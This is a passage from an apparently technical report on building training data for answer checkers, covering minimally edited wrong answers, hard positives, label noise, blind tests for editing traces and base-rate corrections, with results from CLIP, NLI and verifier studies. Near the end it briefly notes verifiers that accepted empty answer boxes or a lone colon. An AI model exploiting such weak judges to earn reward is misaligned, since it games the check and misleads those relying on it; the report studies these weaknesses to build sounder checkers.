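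Some edits are meant to reverse the label by adding or removing "not", inserting words such as "hardly" or "barely", or putting "the general public doubts that" before the claim. Others, such as adding "according to industry insiders", should leave the label unchanged and so produce hard positives, which are edited answers that remain correct. (A strict judge might object that the evidence doesn't mention industry insiders.) Two further edits are replacing a named entity with another of the same category and changing a date or number.

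Rewriting through a graph gives less control than replacing a digit. In one printed example, the program inserted "hardly" before "rejected" but also changed "to be" into "being". A bigger problem was that human annotators agreed with only 13 of 33 reversed labels, compared with 23 of 24 labels that the edit should have preserved. This was after GPT-4o had checked every edited claim against the original and kept supposed reversals only if the two contradicted each other.

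Dhole and colleagues corrected a test set of 200 edited claims by hand. On that set, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.3% after training on the original claims alone and 86.4% after training on both original and edited claims. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.9% and 77.9%. The test used the same kinds of edit as the training data, and the second training set was larger, so the gains don't show that the models became better at judging claims in general. On the unedited claims of FEVER 2.0, a fact-checking dataset, GPT-4o-mini went from 88.5% to 89.7%, a difference of about one claim on a test set of at most 80.

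They also tried choosing edit kinds by need. If the model makes E_m errors on development claims with edit kind m, the chance of drawing that kind for training is

P(m) = E_m / Σ E_k,

where the sum runs over all kinds. In a separate comparison on the full FEVER 2.0 training set, adding edited claims without this weighting reduced accuracy on unedited claims from 89.7% to 86.3%. With the weighting, it stayed at 89.7%. On so small a test set that is a difference of about three claims, but the rule is cheap to apply and keeps the effort away from edits that the checker already catches.

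### Carrying the error through a worked solution

Later lines of a worked solution depend on earlier ones, so editing one line creates a problem that doesn't arise with a single answer. Suppose a model computes 1234 × 5678 by adding the partial products one at a time, and the edit raises the first sum by 10,000.

| Line | Correct | Edited only | Edited and recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 |
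| 2 | 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | 106,252 + 740,400 = 846,652 |
| 3 | 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | 846,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,016,652 |

In the middle version, line 1 ends with 106,252 and line 2 begins with 96,252. A checker can find the mismatch by comparing the two lines, without doing any addition. If all the negatives were like this, the rule "each result must reappear on the next line" would score 100%. The rule accepts every recomputed solution, so it would score 50% on an equal mixture of correct and recomputed solutions. The middle version also ends with the right product, so it is useless as a negative for a checker that looks only at final answers.

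After recomputation, the solution has one false line, and the mistake reaches the answer. Five numbers have changed, all because of one edit. One flaw is that 106,252 has one more digit than 96,252. A developer can keep length from becoming a cue by lowering sums as often as raising them.

Lines 2 and 3 of the recomputed solution are correct sums of wrong inputs. ProcessBench avoids this case by asking only for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids it by labelling prefixes (the solution up to a given line). Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels change at most once.

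For arithmetic, a few lines of code can do the recomputing. Other arguments need a tool that can continue from a false statement. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026), for example, uses a symbolic prover for logical deductions. The case for recomputing so far rests on an argument about shortcuts, and direct comparisons of checkers trained with and without it are still missing. Developers should also keep genuine copying slips, in which line 1 is right but line 2 starts from the wrong number, because models make these mistakes and comparing the lines is the correct way to catch them.

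The edit can introduce an error in either calculation or reasoning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) puts exactly one error into each flawed solution, either in calculation (a dropped term, a flipped sign, an incorrect simplification) or in reasoning (a misapplied rule, an unjustified inference, a leap of logic). The error is always in the first step because the paper aims to train a solver to recover from a bad start. If a checker's training data also kept the error in a fixed position, the checker could learn to examine only that step.

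Another option is to ask a language model to write the flaw. *PRMBench* (2025) gives a model a problem, its answer and a correct solution, and asks for a plausible version with a named type of error. One type is redundancy, defined as steps that can be removed without affecting correctness. A solution with a redundant step is still correct, so a developer who reuses such prompts to train a correctness checker should label these cases as positives or leave them out. The prompt also permits changes to several steps or to the question, so the result may differ from the original by much more than one edit.

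### Why the kinds of edit must vary

A checker trained on one kind of edit may learn to catch only that kind, much as casting out nines catches replaced digits but not swapped ones. The best evidence on how much this happens with trained models comes from research on counterfactually augmented data, which pairs ordinary examples with minimally edited copies whose labels have changed.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to make the edits. For film reviews, the workers reversed the sentiment, kept the text coherent and avoided unnecessary changes. For SNLI, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, they changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. A revision took four or five minutes and cost $0.65,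 and the whole project cost $10,778.

A recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. Training only on revised reviews gave 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on revisions, and training on both gave 81.7% and 92.0%. On SNLI, a network that saw only the hypothesis labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly, which should be impossible without shortcuts. When it was trained on hypotheses from the combined original and revised data, it did little better than chance.

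But the same workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the revised test reviews and the revised training reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on different material. They trained the language model RoBERTa on one of three sets: 8,300 SNLI pairs that were mostly edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or just the 1,700 originals that workers had edited. They measured accuracy on MNLI, a dataset for the same task drawn from ten other sources of text.

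The model trained on the edited set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than one trained on as many ordinary pairs as edited ones. One likely reason is that edited copies repeat most of their words, so the edited set contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. When the testers added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, the model trained on edits did worse than both of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened an existing association between words like "no" and the label "contradiction".

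Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, begin their explanation with a small linear model. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features, x_r, are reliably related to the label and have mean yμ_r. Others, x_s, have mean yμ_s in training but are unrelated to the label at test time. An ideal edit changes all of x_r to values typical of the opposite label and leaves x_s unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, x_s occurs equally with both labels, so least-squares regression gives it zero weight.

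Suppose the edits change only some of the reliable features. The unchanged ones also occur equally with both labels, so they too get a weight of zero, and the model discards information it needs. Joshi and He set the variances and the lengths of μ_r and μ_s to 1 and write μ_r1 for the edited part of μ_r. They measure a model's error as the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the ideal model. According to their proposition, incomplete edits are worse than no edits if a = ‖μ_r1‖² is below about 0.77. Solving the model as they state it gives an error of 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with them, which puts the threshold at 1/2. With either threshold, editing only a small part of the signal increases the error. For example, these formulas give an error of 0.30 at a = 0.25, nearly twice the error without edits.

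They then sorted the workers' edits into kinds and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time. Each SNLI training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, and the baseline was an ordinary SNLI sample of the same size. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantifier changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
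| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 percentage points and lowered it on every other kind of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases generalized better to other kinds, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes most word replacements.

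Transfer was better on the BoolQ reading questions, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other kind of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantifiers. The difference may be due to the mix of edited and ordinary examples. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edits, compared with half of each SNLI set.

Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and added kinds of edit one by one, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the variety. Collecting more edits from the same workers was less useful. The edited data worked better than ordinary SNLI data below about 2,000 examples but worse beyond that, presumably because the workers kept making the same kinds of change. Joshi and He also confirmed the problem with negation. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on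 edits.

This suggests training a checker on small amounts of many kinds of edit rather than a large amount of one kind. Some researchers also relax the requirement that edits be minimal. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) responds to Joshi and He's findings by generating edited questions that vary in many aspects of meaning. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allow larger rewrites of film reviews and report that in some settings these train better sentiment classifiers than edits made by hand. Larger rewrites suit sentiment because the label depends on the text as a whole. In mathematics or code, they change more of the answer, which gives a checker that reads only part of it more differences to find.

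The negative results also depend on a comparison that may not apply to checkers. Huang and colleagues compared edits with an equal number of fresh examples, which is fair when a person has to write either one. But a program can change a digit or swap two arguments with almost no effort, while fresh wrong answers need a model to produce them and someone to label them. A developer will usually add edits to the natural examples available, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding edits to the 1,700 originals did improve accuracy on MNLI.

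## Confirming that the answer is wrong and leaving no trace of the edit

It takes almost no effort to have a program edit correct answers and label every result "wrong", but some of the edited answers will still be correct. Others will be wrong but contain traces of the edit that a checker can spot without looking at the problem.

### Edits that leave the answer correct

Replacing `>` with `>=` made `share_over` wrong. The function below returns the largest number in a list, and here the same edit is harmless.

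```
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

With `>=`, the function sometimes replaces the best value with an equal one but still returns the same number. Software testers call such a version an equivalent mutant. In algebra, swapping the 2 and the 3 in (x + 2)(x + 3) gives the same polynomial. An edited caption or claim can also remain true. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of the caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", which may still describe its photo accurately after "girl" replaces "child".

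A developer can test the edited answers before training on them. The available tests differ in cost and in what they miss:

| Test | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the known answer | almost nothing | correct answers written in another form |
| Running the edited program | computing time and a set of test inputs | faults that no test input triggers |
| Symbolic proof | a formal statement of the problem, sometimes long searches | cases the prover can't settle, conditions missing from the statement |
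| Votes by several models | several model calls per edit | mistakes that the models share |

For a product such as 7,006,652, comparing the edited answer with the correct one is enough to show that it is wrong, because the product has one correct value in one standard form. The membership test in FLaRe is similarly exact.

If an edited program's output differs from the original's on a permitted input, the edit is wrong, assuming that the original is correct. If the outputs agree on every test, the edit may be harmless or the tests may be too weak. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in the programs and models that supply rewards, whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. It therefore treats an accepted answer as unlabelled. A developer can likewise treat an edit that passes all the tests as unlabelled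 and discard it.

Discarding edits that no test catches keeps the labels clean but may remove the subtlest negatives. Suppose each test for `share_over` uses four values and a limit, all random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. At least one value equals the limit in only 0.4% of tests, so a hundred tests catch the `>=` edit only 33% of the time. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 instead, ten tests catch it 98.5% of the time.

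For polynomials, random testing is nearly as good as proof. Two distinct polynomials in x, of degree at most d, are equal at no more than d values of x, so they differ at a random whole number from 1 to N with probability at least 1 − d/N. For quadratics and N = 1,000,000, the chance that one test misses the difference is at most two in a million.

A proof can also establish that an edit is harmless, which no number of passed tests can do for a program with unlimited inputs. In logic, a prover can confirm that an edited step doesn't follow from the steps before it. But no method can determine whether two programs are equivalent in every case, and a proof covers only what the formal statement contains. For example, √(x²) equals x if x is not negative, so a prover that isn't given this condition can't establish that the two expressions are equal.

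Usually only people or models can judge claims in ordinary language. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of calling a harmless edit wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will do so only 0.8% of the time. But requiring a unanimous vote also discards real errors. If each model recognises 80% of them, only 51% pass under the same assumption, and those tend to be the ones that models find easy.

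Assuming that the votes are independent is also optimistic. In Dhole and colleagues' study, people disagreed with most of the reversals that GPT-4o had approved, and more votes from the same model would probably repeat many of those mistakes. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a filter that needs less compute. It corrects the grammar of an edited caption, then uses a sentence-similarity model to check that the caption's meaning differs from the original's. This wouldn't catch the sofa example, since "girl" and "child" differ in meaning and both may fit the photo. Hsieh and colleagues themselves looked at the generated captions and their images.

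### What wrong labels do to training

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports an experiment with wrong labels. The researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with an error, and trained Qwen3-4B as a step checker using one label per solution. They then repeated the training with some of the correct solutions replaced by faulty ones labeled "correct".

| Share of correct solutions replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
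|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1, average of four sets | 64.31 | 62.43 | 62.42 | 62.81 | 61.95 |
| ProcessBench F1, GSM8K only | 78.08 | 72.77 | 76.42 | 74.61 | 73.81 |

At the highest level, 10% of the labels (3,000 of 30,000) were wrong, and the average score was only 2.36 points lower than with clean labels. Most of that drop had already occurred at 5%. The GSM8K score fell by 5.3 points at 5% and then rose by 3.7 at 10%, so some of these differences are probably variation between training runs. In the same setup, removing one detail of the training method lowered the score by 1.85 points.

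Harmless edits cause the opposite error, because they put correct answers among those labelled "wrong". Suppose a share η of the "wrong" answers in a balanced training set is really correct, and the checker can't tell these from the other correct answers. The score that minimises its loss on a correct answer is then 1/(1 + η). With η = 0.2 that is 0.83, so a checker that accepts anything above 0.5 still gives the right verdict. If instead a share η of the "correct" solutions is faulty, the ideal score for a wrong answer rises from 0 to η/(1 + η), or 0.17, and the verdict is still right.

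Harmlessly edited answers often look different from other correct answers. Suppose the original answers always put the smaller number first, as in (x + 2)(x + 3), and the edits sometimes reverse the order. Every answer of the form (x + 3)(x + 2) is then labelled "wrong", so the checker learns to reject that form outright, however small η is.

Work on rewards also suggests that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters as well as their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance of the correct answer. Keeping only the half of this interval above or below the correct answer made the verifier accept fewer wrong answers at the start, but training turned out worse.

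*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) comes closer to the noise from harmless edits, though it studies a model trained on noisy rewards rather than a checker. The researchers separately varied how often correct answers were marked wrong and how often wrong answers were marked correct, then recorded the model's best average score on unit tests. The score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.896 when half of the correct answers were marked wrong, and 0.878 when half of the wrong answers were marked correct. With both rates at 50%, the reward carried no information about correctness, and the score was 0.781.

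Marking correct answers wrong thus did no visible damage, but most of these results come from a single random seed, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference from them. The labeling errors were also random, so the experiment doesn't cover errors concentrated on answers that look edited.

A developer who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. If a share ρ₀ of wrong answers gets a reward of 1 and a share ρ₁ of correct answers gets 0, the average reward is ρ₀ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ₁ for a correct one. Subtracting ρ₀ from each reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ restores the averages to 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues tested this correction with misestimated rates. It still worked when they underestimated the sum of the two rates, but got worse as they overestimated it, because overestimating makes the divisor smaller. Corrected training also beat uncorrected training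 when the error rate depended on the answer's format, so the correction may also help with harmless edits. A developer could hand-check a sample of edits to estimate their error rate, and should choose an estimate on the low side.

Mislabelled answers are harder to find after training. A model that has fitted the wrong labels has a low loss on them, so the common method of looking for high-loss examples can miss them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) moved 40% of the labels in each class of the image dataset CIFAR-100 to a similar class. The trained model reproduced all the wrong labels that the researchers tracked. Its loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.590, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own audit method reached 0.935, so a check after training can work, but only if it doesn't rely on the loss.

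### The blind test

Even when every label is right, the edits may leave traces. A developer can check for them by training a second model on the answers and labels without the questions, and testing it on answers to new problems. On a balanced test set, this model should score about 50%. A clearly higher score means that something in the answers reveals the label. Detecting weak traces requires a large test set, because with 1,100 answers, a score of 53% is only two standard errors above chance.

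This works best for short final answers, because a worked solution can contain an error that is visible without the question. The line 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 is false whatever the question was, so a blind model is correct to reject it. For worked solutions, a developer can limit the blind model to surface features such as length, punctuation and how often each digit occurs.

Hsieh and colleagues tested benchmarks for vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. In these benchmarks, a model must choose between a correct caption and a hard negative, which a program made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words or by adding a negation. Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions without the images to Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and to a second model that checks grammar. Each model picked the caption it scored higher. These text-only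 models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks. Many of the negatives were absurd, such as "The grass is eating the horse", or ungrammatical.

For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible negatives and removed those that still fitted the image. They then placed each remaining pair of captions on a grid according to how much higher each of the two blind models scored the correct caption. They kept equal numbers of pairs in cells opposite each other across the origin, so that the more plausible or more grammatical caption was wrong as often as right. They left out negation because "no" or "not" would always mark the wrong caption.

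On the final 7,512 pairs, the grammar model scored 50% and Vera just over 49% on each kind of edit. The balancing guarantees scores like these for these two models, but it does not protect against cues that neither measures. Training a new text-only model on part of the benchmark would be a stricter test.

Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on hard negatives and compared its accuracy on the old kind of test with its accuracy on SugarCrepe:

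| Fine-tuning data | Old test: replaced | Old test: swapped | Old test: negated | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| With replaced words | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% |
| With swapped words | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| With negations | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
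| Humans | 95.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy by 17 points on the old replacement test, to near human level, but by only 3.5 points on SugarCrepe. Training on negations raised accuracy on negated captions by 38 points but barely changed SugarCrepe scores. A model that rejected every caption containing "not" would show a similar pattern. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models had mostly learned to detect traces of the editing. Some of the gap may also arise because rules produced the training negatives, while ChatGPT produced those in SugarCrepe.

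Balancing a finished dataset means throwing examples away. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) avoids this by starting with an image and an edited copy, each with its own caption. Each caption is correct for its own image and wrong for the other, so it appears once with each label, and a model can't predict the label from the text alone.

The same trick works for answers if the developer also edits the question. For example, the correct answer to 1234 × 5678 is 7,006,652, and the correct answer to 1234 × 5678 + 10,000 is 7,016,652. Each answer is wrong for the other question, so a blind model can't do better than chance across all four combinations.

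### Rejecting correct answers that look edited

A checker that has learned to spot edits will also reject correct answers that look edited. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, measured this in CLIP models with 56,191 test examples. Each example has an image, its original caption, a hard negative from an existing benchmark and a hard positive, which is an edited caption that is still correct. For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". In the swap examples, the hard negative for "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open cat and the crouched door", while the hard positive keeps the same descriptions but mentions the door first.

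A model passes an example if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. If it scores one above and the other below, Kamath and colleagues count the example towards the model's brittleness. In the table, DAC-LLM is a CLIP model that other researchers fine-tuned on hard negatives and several machine-written captions per image. Kamath and colleagues trained the two models listed below it.

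| Model | Replaced: original beats negative | Replaced: both correct captions do | Replaced: brittleness | Swapped: both correct captions do | Swapped: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 61.1% | 21.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |
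| Humans | 97% | 97% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On the usual test with two captions, DAC-LLM looks far better than CLIP. When the harmlessly edited caption (the hard positive) must also score higher than the wrong one, DAC-LLM's accuracy on replacements falls by 38.7 points and it loses most of its advantage. Its average score is 0.134 for wrong captions and 0.131 for harmlessly edited ones. It also gives the original captions lower scores than CLIP does (0.160 against 0.234).

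Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every edited caption was wrong. A model could therefore reduce its loss by giving low scores to anything that looked edited, without learning which edits change the meaning. They say that brittleness rose in almost all cases, which slightly overstates the result. For the seven models from earlier work, it rose in 10 of 14 comparisons with plain CLIP. Models trained only on swapped words, for instance, were slightly less brittle than CLIP on replacements.

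The fairest comparison is between the two models that Kamath and colleagues trained themselves. Both started from CLIP and used the same 591,753 captions with one hard negative each. The second model also trained on a hard positive for each caption, written by the language model Llama 2. Adding hard positives reduced brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9% on replacements and from 25.1% to 22.9% on swaps, both still higher than plain CLIP's. The share of examples that the model passed rose by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 points on swaps, but remained about 39 points below the human score on both. Humans scored 97% rather than 100% on replacements partly because some of the benchmark's "wrong" captions still fit the image.

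Hard positives have to match the kinds of edit in the negatives. A model trained with hard positives and negatives made only by replacement had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, which was worse than training with hard negatives alone. A model trained on hard positives without negatives made the opposite mistake, treating edits as harmless, and passed only 49.8% of the replacement examples.

Freely worded paraphrases are a poor substitute. Kamath and colleagues say adding them to an earlier model, SVLC, made it more brittle. Their brittleness figures are mixed, since brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps. But the share of swap examples the model passed fell from 61.6% to 45.4%.

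Later work suggests the same. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second correct caption, worded differently, to each SugarCrepe pair. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that DAC-LLM outscores CLIP on replacement edits in the original benchmark, 89.4% to 80.0%. When both correct captions must score higher than the wrong one, DAC-LLM trails CLIP, 53.7% to 69.5%.

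Peleg and colleagues join two images side by side and give the pair four correct captions and a wrong one. One correct caption reverses the order of another's two sentences, and the wrong one swaps a word in one sentence with a word in the other. The best version of their method scored 76.0% on replacements and 61.5% on swaps, where plain CLIP scored 45.7%. They acknowledge that a swap occasionally leaves the caption true because the two words mean the same thing.

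Hard positives should also include trivial changes. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that changing punctuation or capitalization affected search results far more than its effect on the text's internal representation would suggest.

All of this evidence comes from models that encode the image and the caption separately and then compare them. An answer checker reads the question and the answer together and may be less prone to the problem. But if every edited answer in the training data is wrong, a checker with any architecture can lower its loss by learning to detect edits.

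### Editing correct answers in the same way

The remedy is to edit correct answers as often as wrong ones, and in the same style. Similarly, *HNC* (2026) fills in correct and wrong captions from the same template and applies the same rules to both.

Even when the same model writes the correct and wrong answers, different instructions can still leave a trace. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), one model writes five correct and five wrong captions for each image. It is instructed to use different wording or focus in the correct captions, but to keep the wrong ones similar to the original in style and length. A model trained on these captions could learn that those closer to the original's style are more often wrong.

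Suppose the question asks for an antiderivative of 2x + 3, which is an expression whose derivative is 2x + 3, and the answer key has x² + 3x + 5. The constant vanishes on differentiation, so any constant is correct, but the coefficient of x must be 3. Each edit below therefore has a correct and a wrong version:

| Edit | Still correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a digit | x² + 3x + 7 | x² + 4x + 5 |
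| Flip a sign | x² + 3x − 5 | x² − 3x + 5 |
| Reverse the order of the terms | 5 + 3x + x² | 5 + 4x + x² |
| Take out a factor of x | x(x + 3) + 5 | x(x + 4) + 5 |

In the last two rows, the wrong version combines the harmless rewriting with a replaced digit. Otherwise the unusual order or the brackets would appear only in correct answers and would themselves signal that an answer is correct.

A program that replaces a random digit and labels every result "wrong" would mislabel x² + 3x + 7 when the problem asks for an antiderivative of 2x + 3. Differentiating the edited answer shows that it is correct, so the developer can keep it as a hard positive.

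Equal numbers of edits can still leave a trace. Suppose the constant in the key is always 5, and the developer replaces the constant in half of the correct answers and the coefficient in all of the wrong ones. Every answer with a constant other than 5 is then correct. On a balanced set, a blind model that accepts those answers and rejects the rest scores 75%. To prevent this, the developer can choose a new random constant for every answer, correct or wrong, and vary the coefficients in the questions over the same range as the replacements. The blind model then scores 50% again, and a checker can judge x² + 4x + 8 only by comparing it with the question.

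## Setting the proportions of wrong answers and near misses

After making and labelling the edits, a developer has to set the share of wrong answers in the training data and the share of near misses among those wrong answers. The other wrong answers may be random negatives or mistakes collected from models. Adding near misses to an existing training set raises both shares, so a developer who wants to change only one also has to remove some examples.

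### One edit per correct answer, or several

When each correct answer has exactly one edited copy, the features that the edit leaves unchanged don't help predict the label. A checker that has learned only those features does best by scoring every answer 0.5.

It takes little work to make several wrong answers from each correct one, each with a single edit. With m such edits, each unedited feature occurs in one correct answer and m wrong ones. These features still don't help the checker tell right answers from wrong ones, but the score that minimises the loss on an answer it can't assess is now 1/(m + 1), or 0.2 with four edits. A checker that accepts only scores above 0.5 will then reject every answer it can't assess. On data with the same mix, it could be right 80% of the time by rejecting every answer.

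Weighting the examples fixes this. If p₀ is the score of the correct answer and p₁ to pₘ are the scores of its edits, the loss for the whole group becomes

−log p₀ − (1/m) Σ log(1 − pᵢ).

The edits together now count as much as the original, and the best uninformed score returns to 0.5.

One weight for the whole dataset isn't enough if some answers have more edits than others. Suppose a developer makes one edit for every step of a worked solution. A three-step solution then has three wrong copies and a ten-step solution has ten, so 25% of the three-step solutions in the training data are correct but only 9% of the ten-step ones, and a checker can use length as a shortcut. Discarding harmless edits can have the same effect, because some originals lose more edits than others. Dividing each edit's weight by the number of edits kept from its original solves both problems.

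If correct answers are plentiful, editing four answers once each is probably better than making four edited versions of one. Both give four negatives, but the first gives more varied text, and Huang and colleagues suspected that repeated wording limited the benefit of training on edited examples.

### How many wrong answers should be near misses

Let h be the share of near misses among the wrong answers, with random numbers making up the rest. For the seven-digit product 7,006,652, a check of the last digit catches nine in ten random numbers and one in seven one-digit edits, so it catches

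0.9(1 − h) + h/7

of all the wrong answers. It accepts every correct answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong answers, therefore falls from 95% at h = 0 to 76% at h = 0.5. Remainder checks behave differently:

| Near-miss share h | Last digit | Remainder modulo 9 | Remainder modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
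| 0.25 | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 76.1% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 98.4% | 100% |

Near misses discourage a checker from reading only part of the answer, but they make it more likely to rely on a checksum. If every wrong answer is a one-digit edit, the checker can reject them all by comparing remainders modulo 11, so training won't teach it to check anything else. Only the random negatives in this mixture penalize this shortcut, because it accepts one in eleven random wrong numbers.

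Training on near misses alone also leaves a checker without examples of badly wrong answers. Every training answer is either correct or one edit from correct, so the loss does not depend on how the checker judges a blank page, an answer to another question or a solution with five mistakes. Such answers do occur. The verifier that Cai and colleagues tested accepted a run of empty answer boxes, and other language-model judges have approved a lone colon. Nothing in the training data prevents a checker from catching 7,016,652 and accepting an empty box, though that would be strange.

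A mixture of random wrong answers and near misses is therefore safer than using only one kind. Butoi and colleagues proposed random and edited strings equally often. That is a sensible starting point, though their results don't show that half is the best share. Whatever the mixture, a developer should measure accuracy on near misses and random negatives separately. At h = 0.1, for example, the last-digit check is 91% accurate overall but accepts six in seven near misses.

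### What the base rate does to a checker's verdicts

The base rate, the share of wrong answers among those the checker is given in use, rarely matches the share in training. Most functions in a working program are correct, whereas most of a model's attempts at a very hard problem are wrong.

Take a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and give it 1,000 answers. If half are wrong, it flags 450 wrong answers and 25 correct ones, so 95% of its flags are right. If only 2% are wrong, it flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the 980 correct ones, and 27% of its flags are right. In general, with base rate b, false-accept rate a and false-reject rate r, the share of flags that are right is

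b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)r].

This share is the checker's precision at finding wrong answers. Its recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags, 1 − a. Of the two, only precision depends on the base rate.

| Wrong answers in use | Flags that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 49% |

The last column matters when the checker's verdict serves as a reward. If a model fails a problem nine times in ten, almost half of the answers this checker rewards are wrong. The first row matters more to a reviewer reading flagged code. At a base rate of 2%, a developer would have to cut the false-reject rate from 5% to 0.2% for 90% of the flags to be right.

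### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, a developer can correct the scores without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong are the product of two factors. One is how much more often wrong answers look like this than correct answers do. The other is b/(1 − b), the odds before anyone has looked at the answer. Moving from base rate b to b′ changes only the second factor. If q is the probability of being wrong according to the checker (1 minus its score), the corrected probability q′ satisfies

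log[q′/(1 − q′)] = log[q/(1 − q)] + log[b′/(1 − b′)] − log[b/(1 − b)].

For a checker trained on balanced data, the last term is zero. A q of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, multiplying these odds by 2/98 gives 0.184, or a probability of 0.155. An answer that the balanced checker scored as 90% likely to be wrong is therefore probably correct. A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and flag an answer only if q is above 0.98.

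The same formula can undo the effect of training with several unweighted edits per answer. It doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects, because adding the same amount to every candidate's log-odds keeps them in the same order.

The correction requires q to be an accurate probability at the old base rate. It also requires both the correct and the wrong answers in use to resemble their counterparts in training. Suppose a checker that looks only at the last digit was trained on a balanced set with random negatives. In training, every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers had the right last digit, so the checker learned to give such answers a q of 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. Now suppose half of the answers in use are still wrong, but all the wrong ones are near misses. Six in seven of these have the right last digit, so the true probability that an answer with the right last digit is wrong is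 6/13, or 0.46. The base rate hasn't changed, so the correction leaves q at 0.09.

### Bug detectors on balanced and realistic data

Both problems have appeared in research on bug detectors. The papers usually call buggy code "positive". In this report's terms, buggy code is a wrong answer, and correct code that a detector flags is a false reject.

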